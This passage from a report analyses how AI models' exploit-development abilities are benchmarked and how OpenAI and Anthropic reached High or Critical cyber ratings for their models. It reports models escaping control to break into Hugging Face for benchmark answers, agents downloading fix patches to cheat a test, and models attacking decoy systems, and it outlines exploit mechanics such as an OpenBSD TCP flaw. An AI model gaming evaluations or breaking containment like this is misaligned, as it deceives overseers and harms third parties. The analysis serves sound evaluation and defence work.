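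This average can hide large differences. A model that earned nine flags on every flaw would score 56% without ever taking control of V8. A model that took full control on 20 flaws and only reached the faulty code on the other 21 would score 55%, from (20 × 100% + 21 × 12.5%) ÷ 41, but would be far more dangerous. A perfect score is unambiguous because it requires arbitrary code execution at least once on all 41 flaws, though the model may still have failed in most of its attempts.

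In May 2026, Lee and Brumley gave each model three attempts per flaw. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws. Of the eight publicly available models, only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so, on one flaw and only when running in OpenAI's own agent software. Less than four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. The scores in the Sol and Astra cards aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI added the rule about full credit for code execution only in the Astra card.

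### A perfect score, partly from memory

OpenAI warned that contamination may have inflated Astra's score. In one task, Astra received the description and patch for a flaw but failed to build a working exploit for it. It then recalled a different V8 flaw, which had also been public for some time, and used that to take control. The check for code execution confirms that the model's instructions ran, but not which flaw the model used.

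Lee and Brumley tried to guard against memorisation. Their grader runs each exploit three times and rearranges the memory each time, so an exploit with a fixed address copied from a published write-up fails. They found 429 submissions containing such addresses, and none earned credit. Rearranging the memory stops a model from copying an exploit, but not from remembering a flaw and writing a fresh exploit for it. Lee and Brumley say they have not ruled out memorisation. They mostly saw models use general techniques, which human researchers also carry over from one flaw to the next.

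According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, an Anthropic post by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), Mythos Preview built an exploit for the flaw that Astra had failed to exploit. It worked almost every time, whereas the public exploits relied on luck. Lee had privately discussed the same technique with the author of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Nobody had published the technique for this flaw, so Mythos Preview almost certainly worked it out itself. Yet ExploitBench gives full credit for code execution whether a model invents the technique or remembers it.

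OpenAI responded by building a refreshed set, which it says contains 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra again did much better than Sol. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, reports that Astra's success rate peaked at nearly 40% and Sol's at about 12%, and that Sol used nearly twice as many tokens (the units of text that a model produces).

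The difference between 100% and 40% doesn't measure contamination, because the first figure credits a model's best result on each flaw over five attempts, while the second appears to be a plain success rate. The newer flaws may also be harder. But Astra still leads Sol on flaws that Astra could not have read about in training, so memory doesn't explain all of its lead.

During these runs, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its exploit chains, although its task was only to exploit public flaws. These finds are better evidence of discovery than its score on the set. Using flaws disclosed after a model's training cutoff prevents it from recalling the answer, but the model is still given the flaw and doesn't have to find it.

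In an updated Anthropic test, Cheng and colleagues used 12 attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. All 12 became public after the tested models' training data ended, and the model has to find the flaw itself. In simulation, Mythos Preview exploited the flaw in all 12 cases, for a total of $35 million. Such a set is useful only for a short time, because any model trained later may have learned the answers.

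### ExploitGym: when a discovery scores as a failure

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. For each flaw, the model gets an input that already triggers it and must turn that input into arbitrary code execution. The model proves success by retrieving a secret string, with no partial credit. A second AI agent then reads the transcript, and the attempt fails if the model used a flaw other than the intended one.

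Under this rule, Mythos Preview got credit for only 157 of the 226 tasks in which it retrieved the secret, and GPT-5.5 for 120 of 210. Wang and colleagues read some of the transcripts from the uncredited tasks and found that the model had usually noticed a more powerful flaw close to the one it was studying. More rarely, it decided that the given flaw was unexploitable and looked for another by reading the source code or even by fuzzing.

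A real discovery can therefore score as a failure. The rule is reasonable for comparing how well models exploit a particular flaw, because without it each model could pick the easiest flaw in an old program. It would also have denied Astra credit for the V8 flaw it recalled. Some of GPT-5.5's 90 uncredited successes may also be recall, since the tasks use old versions of software and Wang and colleagues note that models may already know about other flaws in them. To separate discovery from recall, evaluators would have to compare each flaw with public records and test it on the current version of the software.

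The main results also come from programs with standard defences switched off. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with defences on, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. The headline scores therefore greatly overstate what these models could do to hardened targets. However, the two-hour limit understated Mythos Preview's ability, because it was still solving new tasks well after that point.

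A model can also try to obtain the answers. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the models behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face were being tested on ExploitGym and had inferred that Hugging Face held the solutions. OpenAI tested Astra on 869 of the tasks in a newer version of ExploitGym that stays offline throughout. It also built a simulated test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with decoy targets in the surrounding systems. OpenAI found that Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

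### SEC-bench Pro and Sandbox Bench: finding the flaw

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to find the flaw. The model gets an old version of a large program, the paths of the relevant source files, the general type of flaw and the type of error to expect, but not the description, the patch or the input that triggers the flaw. It has 90 minutes to produce a proof of concept and doesn't need to build a full exploit.

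The test now covers 344 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and SpiderMonkey (Firefox's JavaScript engine). GPT-5.5 did best, solving 58%. OpenAI has used the May 2026 version, which has 183 flaws and no Linux tasks.

This is much closer to how Ivan Fratric found the Dolby flaw, by reading code and looking for a mistake. But naming the right files greatly narrows the search in a program with millions of lines, and every flaw in the test is already public. *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of finding and repairing flaws, gives fewer hints. Agents learn neither the type of weakness nor its location, and the best ones repaired 79% of the flaws within four attempts.

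Hiding the answer doesn't help if the model can find it on the web. In transcripts of earlier runs with internet access, Lee and colleagues saw agents open the exact change that fixed a flaw, download its patch and, in one case, fetch the original triggering input. GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks in those runs, compared with 106 offline. The gap doesn't show exactly how much cheating helped, because the grading was also stricter in the offline runs.

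OpenAI's Sandbox Bench comes closest to testing real discovery. It has 22 challenges, and OpenAI describes all but one of the flaws as zero-days. The targets are runtimes (programs that execute other code), parsers for particular file formats, and proxies that control what leaves a network, all similar to software in OpenAI's own systems. The model gets the source code and an isolated copy of the target, and must recover a protected string to prove it succeeded.

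Astra succeeded on 10 of the 22 (four of the five runtimes, five of the fourteen parsers and one of the three proxies), and Sol on one. A gap this large is unlikely to be luck, even in a small set. Contamination is also an unlikely explanation, since the maintainers of nearly all this software did not know about the flaws.

Sandbox Bench still differs from searching real software, because OpenAI had already chosen 22 targets and set up a secret to recover in each. A researcher facing an unfamiliar product doesn't know whether it has a usable flaw. The test will also become less useful for new models as OpenAI reports the flaws and they stop being zero-days.

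### Faulty graders and saturated tests

Even a well-designed task can produce a misleading score if the grader is wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) audited CVE-Bench and reduced its overestimate of performance by 33%. One problem was the grading of SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a website's input. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on hacking agents, used version 2.1.0 of CVE-Bench because of the problems with the original, while OpenAI used version 1.0 for Sol.

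SEC-bench Pro shows how hard it is to find a good rule for counting successes. The simplest rule is to count any crash, but a model may have crashed the program through an unrelated bug. On V8, this rule would have credited Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 42 flaws, when Lee and colleagues could confirm only 23. A stricter rule, common in other tests, requires a crash before the fix and a clean run afterwards. It would have rejected 204 of 464 valid successes, often because the fixed version still ended with a harmless error.

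Lee and colleagues therefore use a language model as the judge, comparing what happens on the vulnerable, fixed and latest versions. They checked its verdicts by hand and found no errors on the two browser engines. But when OpenAI tested on the same engines, it found that the public grader couldn't reliably trace a crash to the right source files. OpenAI added a second agent, which checks whether repairing those files stops the proof of concept from working. The results may differ because stronger models produce more unusual proofs of concept, which are harder to judge.

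Two of ExploitGym's authors checked its judges' decisions on 58 transcripts. The judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with them every time. The judge based on Claude made two mistakes, both times crediting an exploit that had used an unrelated bug. Only the Claude judge graded Mythos Preview's runs, so that model's total of 157 may be slightly too high.

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. *CyberEvolver* lists CVE-Bench scores rising from about 10% in March 2025 to 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, though the testers used different settings. In Astra's card, OpenAI retired both CVE-Bench and its own capture-the-flag set because they were saturated. In June 2026, Epoch AI still counted ExploitBench among the new tests on which models had room to improve, but Astra reached the maximum score within three months. Astra also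 solved 99.2% of SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test built from privately written programs to avoid contamination, in the first card to include the test.

This is a serious problem for rule-out tests. Once every new model passes them, a developer has to find harder tests or look at what the model can do to real software.

### What to check before a find counts

Real software comes with no list of its unknown flaws, so people have to establish what the model found. First, someone other than the model triggers the flaw again on an untouched copy of the current release. Most candidates fail this check. Of the 3,486 proofs of concept that the SEC-bench Pro judge rejected, only 132 caused a genuine crash.

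Results can also depend on whether the test runs with administrator rights. Lee and colleagues took 73 of GPT-5.5's apparent successes against Linux, all on flaws that an ordinary user should be able to trigger, and reran them without those rights. Of the 73, 49 no longer worked.

Novelty is harder to establish. While grading, Lee and colleagues noticed that some proofs of concept also crashed the latest version of the software, which already contained every published fix. They found two zero-days in V8 and an apparent one in SpiderMonkey, which turned out to be a duplicate of a flaw already reported. A crash in the latest version therefore shows that a flaw is unfixed, but not that it is unknown. The duplicate could still count as a zero-day under Ablon and Bogart's looser definition, but not under the stricter one.

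A model can discover a new flaw while drawing on its memory of old ones. If it remembers one bug and uses the same idea to find a similar bug that nobody knew about, it has discovered the second bug. Human researchers often work this way.

A flaw's severity needs separate evidence. In VulnLMP, its earlier test on real software, OpenAI treated crashes only as leads until someone could demonstrate a security effect. Google fixed both V8 zero-days from SEC-bench Pro but paid a reward for only one, $20,000 for a flaw that allowed an escape from V8's sandbox. Models' own severity ratings aren't a safe substitute for this evidence. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* lists accurate judgement of a new zero-day's severity among the skills the company was still trying to improve in a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

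Confirmation from the maintainers helps with most of these checks because they can see private reports that outsiders can't, and they know whether people actually use the tested configuration. A fix is strong evidence that the flaw was real, but weak evidence of how severe it was. Confirmation may also come after the results are published. OpenAI was still reporting to the maintainers the two zero-days from the refreshed ExploitBench set when it published Astra's results.

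How much credit the model gets for a find depends on how much humans helped. In the $20,000 case, an agent produced the input that exposed the flaw, but Lee and colleagues say they worked out how to use the flaw for arbitrary code execution themselves. The agent therefore deserves credit for the discovery, but much less for the exploit. In its later expert-led tests of Astra, OpenAI let the experts supervise for safety and check the results, but barred them from suggesting ideas or steering the research.

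## Why did OpenAI rate one model High and the next Critical?

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical mainly because it turned unknown flaws in two hardened products into complete, working attacks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, found many flaws in OpenAI's pre-release tests but built no complete attack on a hardened target. The difference in ability is real, but OpenAI also changed its tests between the two models, and its evidence on Astra fits some parts of the Critical definition much better than others.

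### The verdicts from February to September 2026

OpenAI says the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity was GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026. It later treated GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.5 Thinking and the three GPT-5.6 models (Sol and the smaller Terra and Luna) the same way. A model could be treated as High without proof that it had reached that level, because OpenAI had said in December 2025 that it would plan as though each new model could be High. The evidence was better by GPT-5.6, since all three models beat the capture-the-flag score that OpenAI uses as a sign of High ability.

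On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later.

The August announcement required much less evidence than the September one. OpenAI could say in August that it could not rule out Critical once Astra did too well on tests that a weaker model would fail, but it had to see Astra do what the definition of Critical describes before giving it that rating in September.

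### How OpenAI ruled out Critical for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI used a test called VulnLMP, an open-ended search for flaws in real software, to rule out Critical for Sol. It gave Sol the source code of widely used, hardened programs, including browsers, and let it work for days at a time with a lot of computing power. Sol had to choose a promising part of the program, build tools to study it, discard misleading crashes and try to turn a remaining bug into something an attacker could use. The software around the model could run many lines of investigation in parallel.

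OpenAI counted crashes only as leads, so to get credit, Sol had to supply files that reproduced a security effect, not just a report claiming one. A separate checker then had to confirm the effect.

In its best runs, Sol found credible memory-corruption flaws in hardened targets. It used some of them to gain partial control, such as reading or changing memory it should not have been able to access. GPT-5.5 had only caused a crash with one of these flaws, while Sol turned it into a controlled effect. But Sol produced no functional exploit of critical severity in any of the programs in their standard configurations. OpenAI thought Sol was limited mainly by its judgement about exploits. It searched widely enough, but it was poor at deciding which leads deserved the most effort and at recognising bugs that could only crash the program.

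This rule-out test is logically sound for the exploit route to Critical, because a model that can't build a top-severity exploit for any hardened program can't build exploits of every severity for many of them. For the attack route, OpenAI reported that Sol and Terra could not autonomously attack hardened targets from start to finish.

A failed hunt, though, shows only what the model could do with the tools and time it had. OpenAI didn't say how many programs or hunts there were, or give the computing cost, so outsiders can't judge how hard it tried. It said the hunts were supervised and redirected along the way, but not who or what redirected them. If people did, Sol had more help than Astra later got, which makes its failure stronger evidence of its limits.

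### Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system

OpenAI never published a VulnLMP result for Astra. In Astra's system card, it replaced the test with automated benchmarks and expert-led assessments. Three of those benchmarks (ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SEC-bench Pro) had appeared in Sol's card too, but only as "informational" tests that did not count towards either threshold. OpenAI set numerical marks for its tests of Critical ability in biology, such as 0.60 on predicting how mutations change a protein, but none for the cyber benchmarks. The expert-led assessments are therefore the most direct evidence for Astra's rating.

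In these assessments, OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and builds, and common tools such as debuggers. Astra ran in Codex, OpenAI's standard software for coding agents, with web access and up to 64 subagents (helper agents that share the work). The experts could supervise for safety and check results but could not contribute ideas.

Sol was held back by its lack of judgement, and this last rule made the assessments test that judgement in Astra. People who hunt for flaws with an AI agent usually point it at a part of the program they know well and pull it out of dead ends. Astra had to choose where to look and get out of dead ends by itself.

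In the browser assessment, Astra found several unknown flaws and built a working exploit chain after 29 hours. The experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public product's security defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official stable release, which took another 12 hours. The final chain escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file.

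The missing defences matter a great deal to the rating. OpenAI had ruled out Critical for Sol because the model had no exploit in a *standard* configuration. By that rule, the result of Astra's first 29 hours, though impressive, would not have been evidence of Critical ability. The further 12 hours of work provided that evidence.

In the operating-system assessment, Astra took less than 12 hours to find several unknown flaws in the latest source code of a hardened kernel and build a working privilege-escalation exploit, which turns an ordinary user into an administrator. OpenAI's two accounts of this exploit don't quite match. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that Astra had combined several flaws into a chain. In the system card two days later, it wrote that Astra had used one flaw to complete the exploit. Either version would be a serious attack, but the number of flaws matters for judging how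 difficult it was.

The hours are also clock time. If all 64 subagents had worked throughout, the 41 hours on the browser would have come to about 2,600 hours of agent work. The elapsed time is still short by human standards. The exploit developers whom Ablon and Bogart studied took a median of 22 days to turn a promising flaw into a finished exploit, not counting the time spent finding the flaw.

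OpenAI describes "several" long assessments on real targets and gives results for one browser and one kernel. It doesn't say how many targets or runs there were, or report any failures. Two successes in three attempts would be much more alarming than two in thirty. OpenAI had a good reason to withhold the products' names, since the flaws might remain unpatched, but without the names readers can't check how well protected the targets were.

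### What Irregular found

Irregular tested Sol and Astra for OpenAI on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model gets a goal that the testers can verify, but there is no planted flaw and no known path to the goal. Depending on the challenge, the model may have to find a new flaw or exploit a known one in a realistic configuration, so solving a challenge does not necessarily mean that it found a zero-day.

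| Model | Round of testing | Challenges solved | Easy | Medium | Hard | Elite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | For Sol's card | 11 of 205 | 6% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | For Sol's card | 19 of 197 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | For Astra's card | 34 of 226 | 14% | 15% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | For Astra's card | 86 of 226 | 63% | 30% | 39% | 0% |

Only results from the same round are comparable. Sol's score rose from about 10% to 15% between rounds, probably because the set of challenges had changed. In the later round, Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol, and Irregular estimated that each of Astra's successes cost about a third as much as Sol's. This is the best like-for-like evidence that Astra was a large improvement over Sol, because the same outside testers ran both models on the same challenges.

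However, OpenAI says Sol found several real zero-days affecting widely used systems before Astra did. One allowed database users with read-only access to change and delete data, and another allowed a malicious phone app to read other apps' private data. GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe of Sol's zero-days. OpenAI rated both Sol and GPT-5.5 High, so finding serious zero-days in popular products was not enough for a Critical rating.

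Astra's findings went further. It found a flaw in a widely used open-source database and built an exploit that ran its own code on the server. On an up-to-date phone, it found a way for an app with permission to read text messages to change or delete them too. It also took control of the JavaScript engine of a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox for that challenge. OpenAI's card lists browsers among the products in which Astra found zero-days but doesn't mention that the sandbox was off, which makes that result look stronger than it was.

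Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven Elite challenges. Seven is a small sample, and a model with a one-in-three chance of solving each challenge would still fail all seven about 6% of the time. Irregular also sorts challenges by predicted difficulty, and its predictions are imperfect, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Still, the broader finding that no attack on a fully hardened target succeeded is hard to attribute to bad luck on seven tasks.

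OpenAI reports that Astra broke a hardened browser and a hardened kernel, but Astra failed against hardened targets in Irregular's tests. The targets may have been different. The conditions certainly were, because Irregular worked without public internet access, whereas OpenAI gave Astra the web, source code and dozens of subagents for up to 41 hours. The two organisations may also define "hardened" differently. If OpenAI's account is accurate, its two successes show that Astra can break such a target, even if it failed elsewhere. Irregular's failures are evidence of how often it can, which is just as important because the definition includes the word "many".

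### The Critical definition, word by word

OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold but did not specify by which of the two routes. The expert-led assessments were designed to test the exploit route, which requires a model to produce working zero-day exploits of every severity against many hardened and important systems without human help.

The evidence is strongest for the "functional" part of the definition. Astra's browser chain ran commands on the computer, and its kernel exploit gave administrator control. Both go far beyond causing a crash. OpenAI gives no figure for how reliably either attack works, but the definition doesn't require reliability.

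The "zero-day" label is also fairly well supported. OpenAI describes the flaws as previously unknown and reported them promptly to the maintainers. But it published no confirmation from the maintainers that the flaws were new to them. Astra also had web access, so it could in principle have come across a public discussion of a bug that nobody had fixed.

OpenAI's rules for "without human intervention" were about as strict as anyone could reasonably expect. People still chose the targets and supplied the source code, which someone attacking a closed-source product wouldn't have. The experts' request that Astra move the browser exploit to the stable release is harder to reconcile with that phrase. They gave Astra no technical help, but they noticed a problem it had apparently missed and told it to carry on. A fully autonomous attacker would have stopped after 29 hours with an exploit for the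 wrong build. The intervention seems small compared with 41 hours of unaided work, though it came at the decisive moment.

The evidence for "all severity levels" is much weaker. OpenAI published no severity ratings for the flaws in the browser and the kernel. The browser chain would presumably rank near the top of any scale. The kernel exploit would rank lower, because the attacker first needs an account on the machine. Irregular's tests cover more of the range, from tampering with text messages to a flaw that let people without a login read and change data in a widely used cloud database. But Irregular did not count any of those products as fully hardened. OpenAI has therefore shown exploits across a wide range of severities and exploits in hardened systems, but mostly in different products.

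The same problem is worse for "many", because Astra broke only two hardened products in the expert-led assessments. The other evidence of breadth comes from easier targets, so it doesn't show that Astra can break many hardened systems. Those targets include the products in FrontierCyber and the 10 runtimes, parsers and proxies that Astra broke in OpenAI's Sandbox Bench. OpenAI says its security does not depend on the layer of software tested in Sandbox Bench, because it keeps further barriers behind it.

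There is still a decent argument for rating Astra Critical. Once a model has broken a hardened browser in two days without human guidance, attacking ten more products takes mainly time and computing power. Waiting for ten successes would also mean running ten more dangerous experiments. The main reason to hesitate is Irregular's results, which suggest that some hardened targets would resist attack. The rating seems reasonable as a precaution, although the evidence doesn't quite meet the literal definition.

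The case for a Critical rating would not have been easier to make by the attack route, which requires new strategies against hardened targets, carried out from start to finish. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of simulated attacks with many stages, Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for Sol, and it solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once. That is a big improvement in planning and recovery from mistakes. But on Irregular's separate tests of evasion, Astra scored 52%, barely above Sol's 51%, so it would presumably struggle against a target that somebody is actively watching.

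### GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2

On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with further training for security work, to a small group of approved customers. It rated this model Critical too. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the model as a tool for finding and confirming exploitable flaws while staying within limits that researchers set. Two of the model's results got most of the press attention, and they are evidence of different things.

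In Firefox, the model found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) adds that the model showed 30 known issues to be more serious than people had thought. The 81 flaws are good evidence that the model can find unknown vulnerabilities, and Mozilla judged their severity itself. OpenAI never published that kind of outside check for Astra's browser and kernel attacks. But OpenAI supplied evidence and repeatable tests for the Firefox flaws, not a working exploit for each.

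The Linux result is mostly evidence that the model can exploit flaws. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated pipeline in which agents look for flaws in the Linux kernel, confirm them, try to exploit them and write patches. The model reproduced 1,724 flaws and built working exploits for 948, or 55%. All 948 are privilege escalations, so an attacker would already need to be running code on the machine. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), relaying an Axios report, mentions at least 10 new techniques.

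The 55% rate is higher than any that human practitioners reported to Ablon and Bogart, but the pipeline had already discarded anything it couldn't reproduce.

Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports that people were already discussing a third of the flaws in public, so it would be wrong to call the 948 flaws zero-days. If that share applies to the exploited flaws, about 630 were not under public discussion, though the maintainers may have known about some of those privately. Even 630 would be extraordinary for one run, but headlines about AI "finding" nearly a thousand flaws also count those that other people had already spotted.

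The run cost $1.2 million in model usage. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts this at about $1,280 per exploited flaw. Ablon and Bogart estimated that a human-built exploit cost just under $30,000, excluding searches that found nothing, whereas OpenAI's total covers the whole run. However, OpenAI's figure leaves out the cost of building the pipeline, and some of the human-built exploits were probably worth far more to an attacker than another way to become administrator on Linux.

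These results help a bit with "many", one of the gaps in the case for Astra, because Firefox and the Linux kernel are both important, well-studied systems. The 948 exploits still count as only one system, though. A third product is Brotli, a compression library that much other software relies on. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) lists a critical Brotli flaw with a score of 9.2 out of 10. According to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models helped build exploits that used the flaw to run code remotely in affected programs.

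All this evidence is about a model with extra training, and only indirectly about Astra. InternetUA gives GPT-6 Cyber 40.3% and Astra 32% on a test of attacking web applications without their source code, so Astra seems to have most of the underlying ability. On another test, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks and Astra refused all of them. That result reflects willingness, so it doesn't show that Astra couldn't have done the tasks.

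OpenAI published its latest card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November, less than eleven weeks after Astra's. It covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI still has separate groups of biology tests for High and Critical, but its cybersecurity tests consist of one group to "inform the assessment" of Critical and some informational tests, with no group for High. Nine months after first treating a model as High, OpenAI apparently no longer considers it worth testing whether a new flagship model reaches that level.

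### Was GPT-5.6 Sol really below Critical?

Bot Mutiny reports that Sol, using the same pipeline, also built working exploits for 166 Linux flaws. GPT-6 Cyber built more than five times as many, but Sol's result is still uncomfortable because OpenAI had kept it below Critical on the grounds that it could not produce a functional critical-severity exploit in any of the programs in VulnLMP.

OpenAI can defend both statements. The Linux kernel may not have been among the VulnLMP targets, and a privilege escalation may not count as critical severity. Others had already spotted some of the flaws, and one kernel is not "many" systems. But OpenAI later cited a privilege escalation in a hardened kernel as half of its expert-led evidence that Astra was Critical. Sol may have been able to produce something similar all along, with better software around it.

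GPT-5.6-Cyber raises the same doubt. OpenAI introduced this specialised version of Sol in August and, OpenAI says, trained it to get better at tasks such as finding zero-days and developing exploit chains. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* notes that OpenAI still rated it High. The Hacker News (2026) lists what it had helped to find by then:

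- two unknown flaws in V8 that an attacker could chain to escape its sandbox
- at least five flaws in a popular mobile operating system, including a chain from an untrusted app to higher privileges
- three critical flaws in a popular database, one of them a remote path to running code
- over 400 flaws in a popular kernel that can lead to privilege escalation

GPT-5.6-Cyber's findings cover four kinds of product, twice as many as Astra's published expert-led results. The model rated High therefore has at least as good a case as the one rated Critical for meeting the word "many" in the Critical threshold. Astra's advantage is that it produced complete exploits on its own. GPT-5.6-Cyber's V8 chain would still leave an attacker inside the browser's outer sandbox, and a flaw that "can lead to" privilege escalation is not yet an exploit. OpenAI also didn't claim that GPT-5.6-Cyber had worked without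 people directing it.

OpenAI seems to have drawn the line between High and Critical at complete, unassisted attacks on hardened products. That is a sensible place for it, and it is close to the definition's terms "functional" and "without human intervention". Benchmark scores also rose between the High and Critical models, though by very different amounts. On OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, Sol broke only one of the 22 targets and Astra broke 10. The rise on ExploitGym was smaller, from 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber to 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, according to The Hacker News.

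The harder problem is that a rule-out test measures what a model can do with a particular set of tools, but the result is treated as a rating of the model alone. Sol's rating depended on what it could do in VulnLMP, and it did more when OpenAI later built a better pipeline. Outsiders with access to a model can also build better tools, sometimes within weeks, so a developer that rules out a threshold at release has to consider what the same model might do with tools built later.

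## What have Anthropic's system cards reported, and did any threshold apply?

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, largely because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's scaling policy had no written definition to compare the model with, whereas OpenAI had one for GPT-6 Astra five months later. Anthropic does sort models into two tiers of cyber risk in its Frontier Compliance Framework, but it put even the stronger successors of Mythos Preview in the lower tier. It chose its strictest cyber safeguards by judgement, not because a threshold required them.

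### Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests

Early in 2026, Anthropic's best model was Claude Opus 4.6, which was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, all of which were real. But when Anthropic asked the model to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff began using widely on 24 February, improved on Opus 4.6 at both tasks, but far more at exploitation.

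CyberGym, one of the tests in Mythos Preview's system card, contains 1,507 known vulnerabilities (N-days) in open-source software. The model gets a general description of each vulnerability and has to find and trigger it. Anthropic allowed one attempt per task. Mythos Preview scored 0.83, reproducing about 1,250 of the flaws, while Opus 4.6 scored 0.67. Because the flaws were already known, a model may have read about some of them in training. The grading is stricter than counting crashes. In its June card, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview crashed the target in 97.1% of the tasks but reproduced the intended flaw in only 83.1%.

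The Firefox 147 test measures whether a model can exploit bugs. Anthropic built it from crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, all of which Mozilla fixed in the next version. The model gets 50 categories of crash and a copy of Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs without the browser's sandbox and other outer defences. The prompt names one category as a starting point, but the model has to survey the available crashes and pick a bug worth developing into an exploit. To succeed, it must copy a secret to another directory, which requires arbitrary code execution. Anthropic runs five attempts per category, or 250 in all, and gives half marks for partial control.

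Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview produced working exploits in 181 of 250 attempts (about 72%) and gained partial control in another 29 (about 12%). However, Anthropic found that almost every successful attempt relied on the same two bugs, whichever category it had started from. When Anthropic removed the crashes caused by those bugs and repeated the test, the rate of full code execution fell to 4.4%.

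The 72% therefore means that Mythos Preview could reliably spot the two most promising bugs among many and exploit them, not that it could exploit most Firefox crashes. This skill is valuable, and OpenAI thought the lack of it held GPT-5.6 Sol back. An attacker also needs only one good bug. But the 181 exploits mostly use two bugs, so they don't show that the model could exploit a wide range of them. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview used four distinct bugs to run code, and Opus 4.6 used one.

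Anthropic also tests whether models can find vulnerabilities without clues, using programs from Google's OSS-Fuzz project. The model gets an entry point, a place where a fuzzer can feed data into the program, and must cause the worst crash it can. Carlini and colleagues ran the models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points and graded the crashes in five tiers of severity. Opus 4.6 caused one crash at the third tier and none above it. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two lowest tiers and reached the top tier on ten fully patched targets, where it could redirect the program to instructions of its choosing.

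Those 595 crashes are about 8.5% of the entry points. In the June card, Anthropic reports a 76.7% success rate for the same model on OSS-Fuzz, but by then it had cut the test to about 830 entry points with known crashing inputs. That comes to about 640 crashes, close to the original number, so the percentage seems to have risen ninefold mainly because Anthropic dropped the targets that weren't known to crash. Success rates on real software therefore mean little to readers who don't know how the testers chose the software.

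### What Mythos Preview found in real software

In Anthropic's search for zero-days, Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in an isolated container and gave Mythos Preview a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies of the model and, to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, pointed each at a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then checked whether each reported bug was real and worth attention. People chose the programs and wrote the prompt, but in almost all cases gave no further help.

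One find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The flaw lets a remote attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responds to TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. TCP numbers every byte, so a receiver that misses some data can acknowledge the ranges it did get, and the sender needs to resend only the rest. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. When an acknowledgement arrives, OpenBSD checks that the end of the acknowledged range is plausible but doesn't check the start, a mistake that is harmless by itself.

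The second mistake is in how OpenBSD updates the list. If one acknowledgement deletes the only gap and also makes the system add a new one, OpenBSD tries to attach the new gap to an entry that no longer exists, and the machine crashes. That should be impossible, because the start of the acknowledged range would have to be both below the gap and above the highest acknowledged byte. But the byte numbers are 32-bit and wrap round, and OpenBSD compares two of them by the sign of their difference. If an attacker sets the start about 2^31 away from the real numbers, the subtraction overflows in both comparisons and both checks pass.

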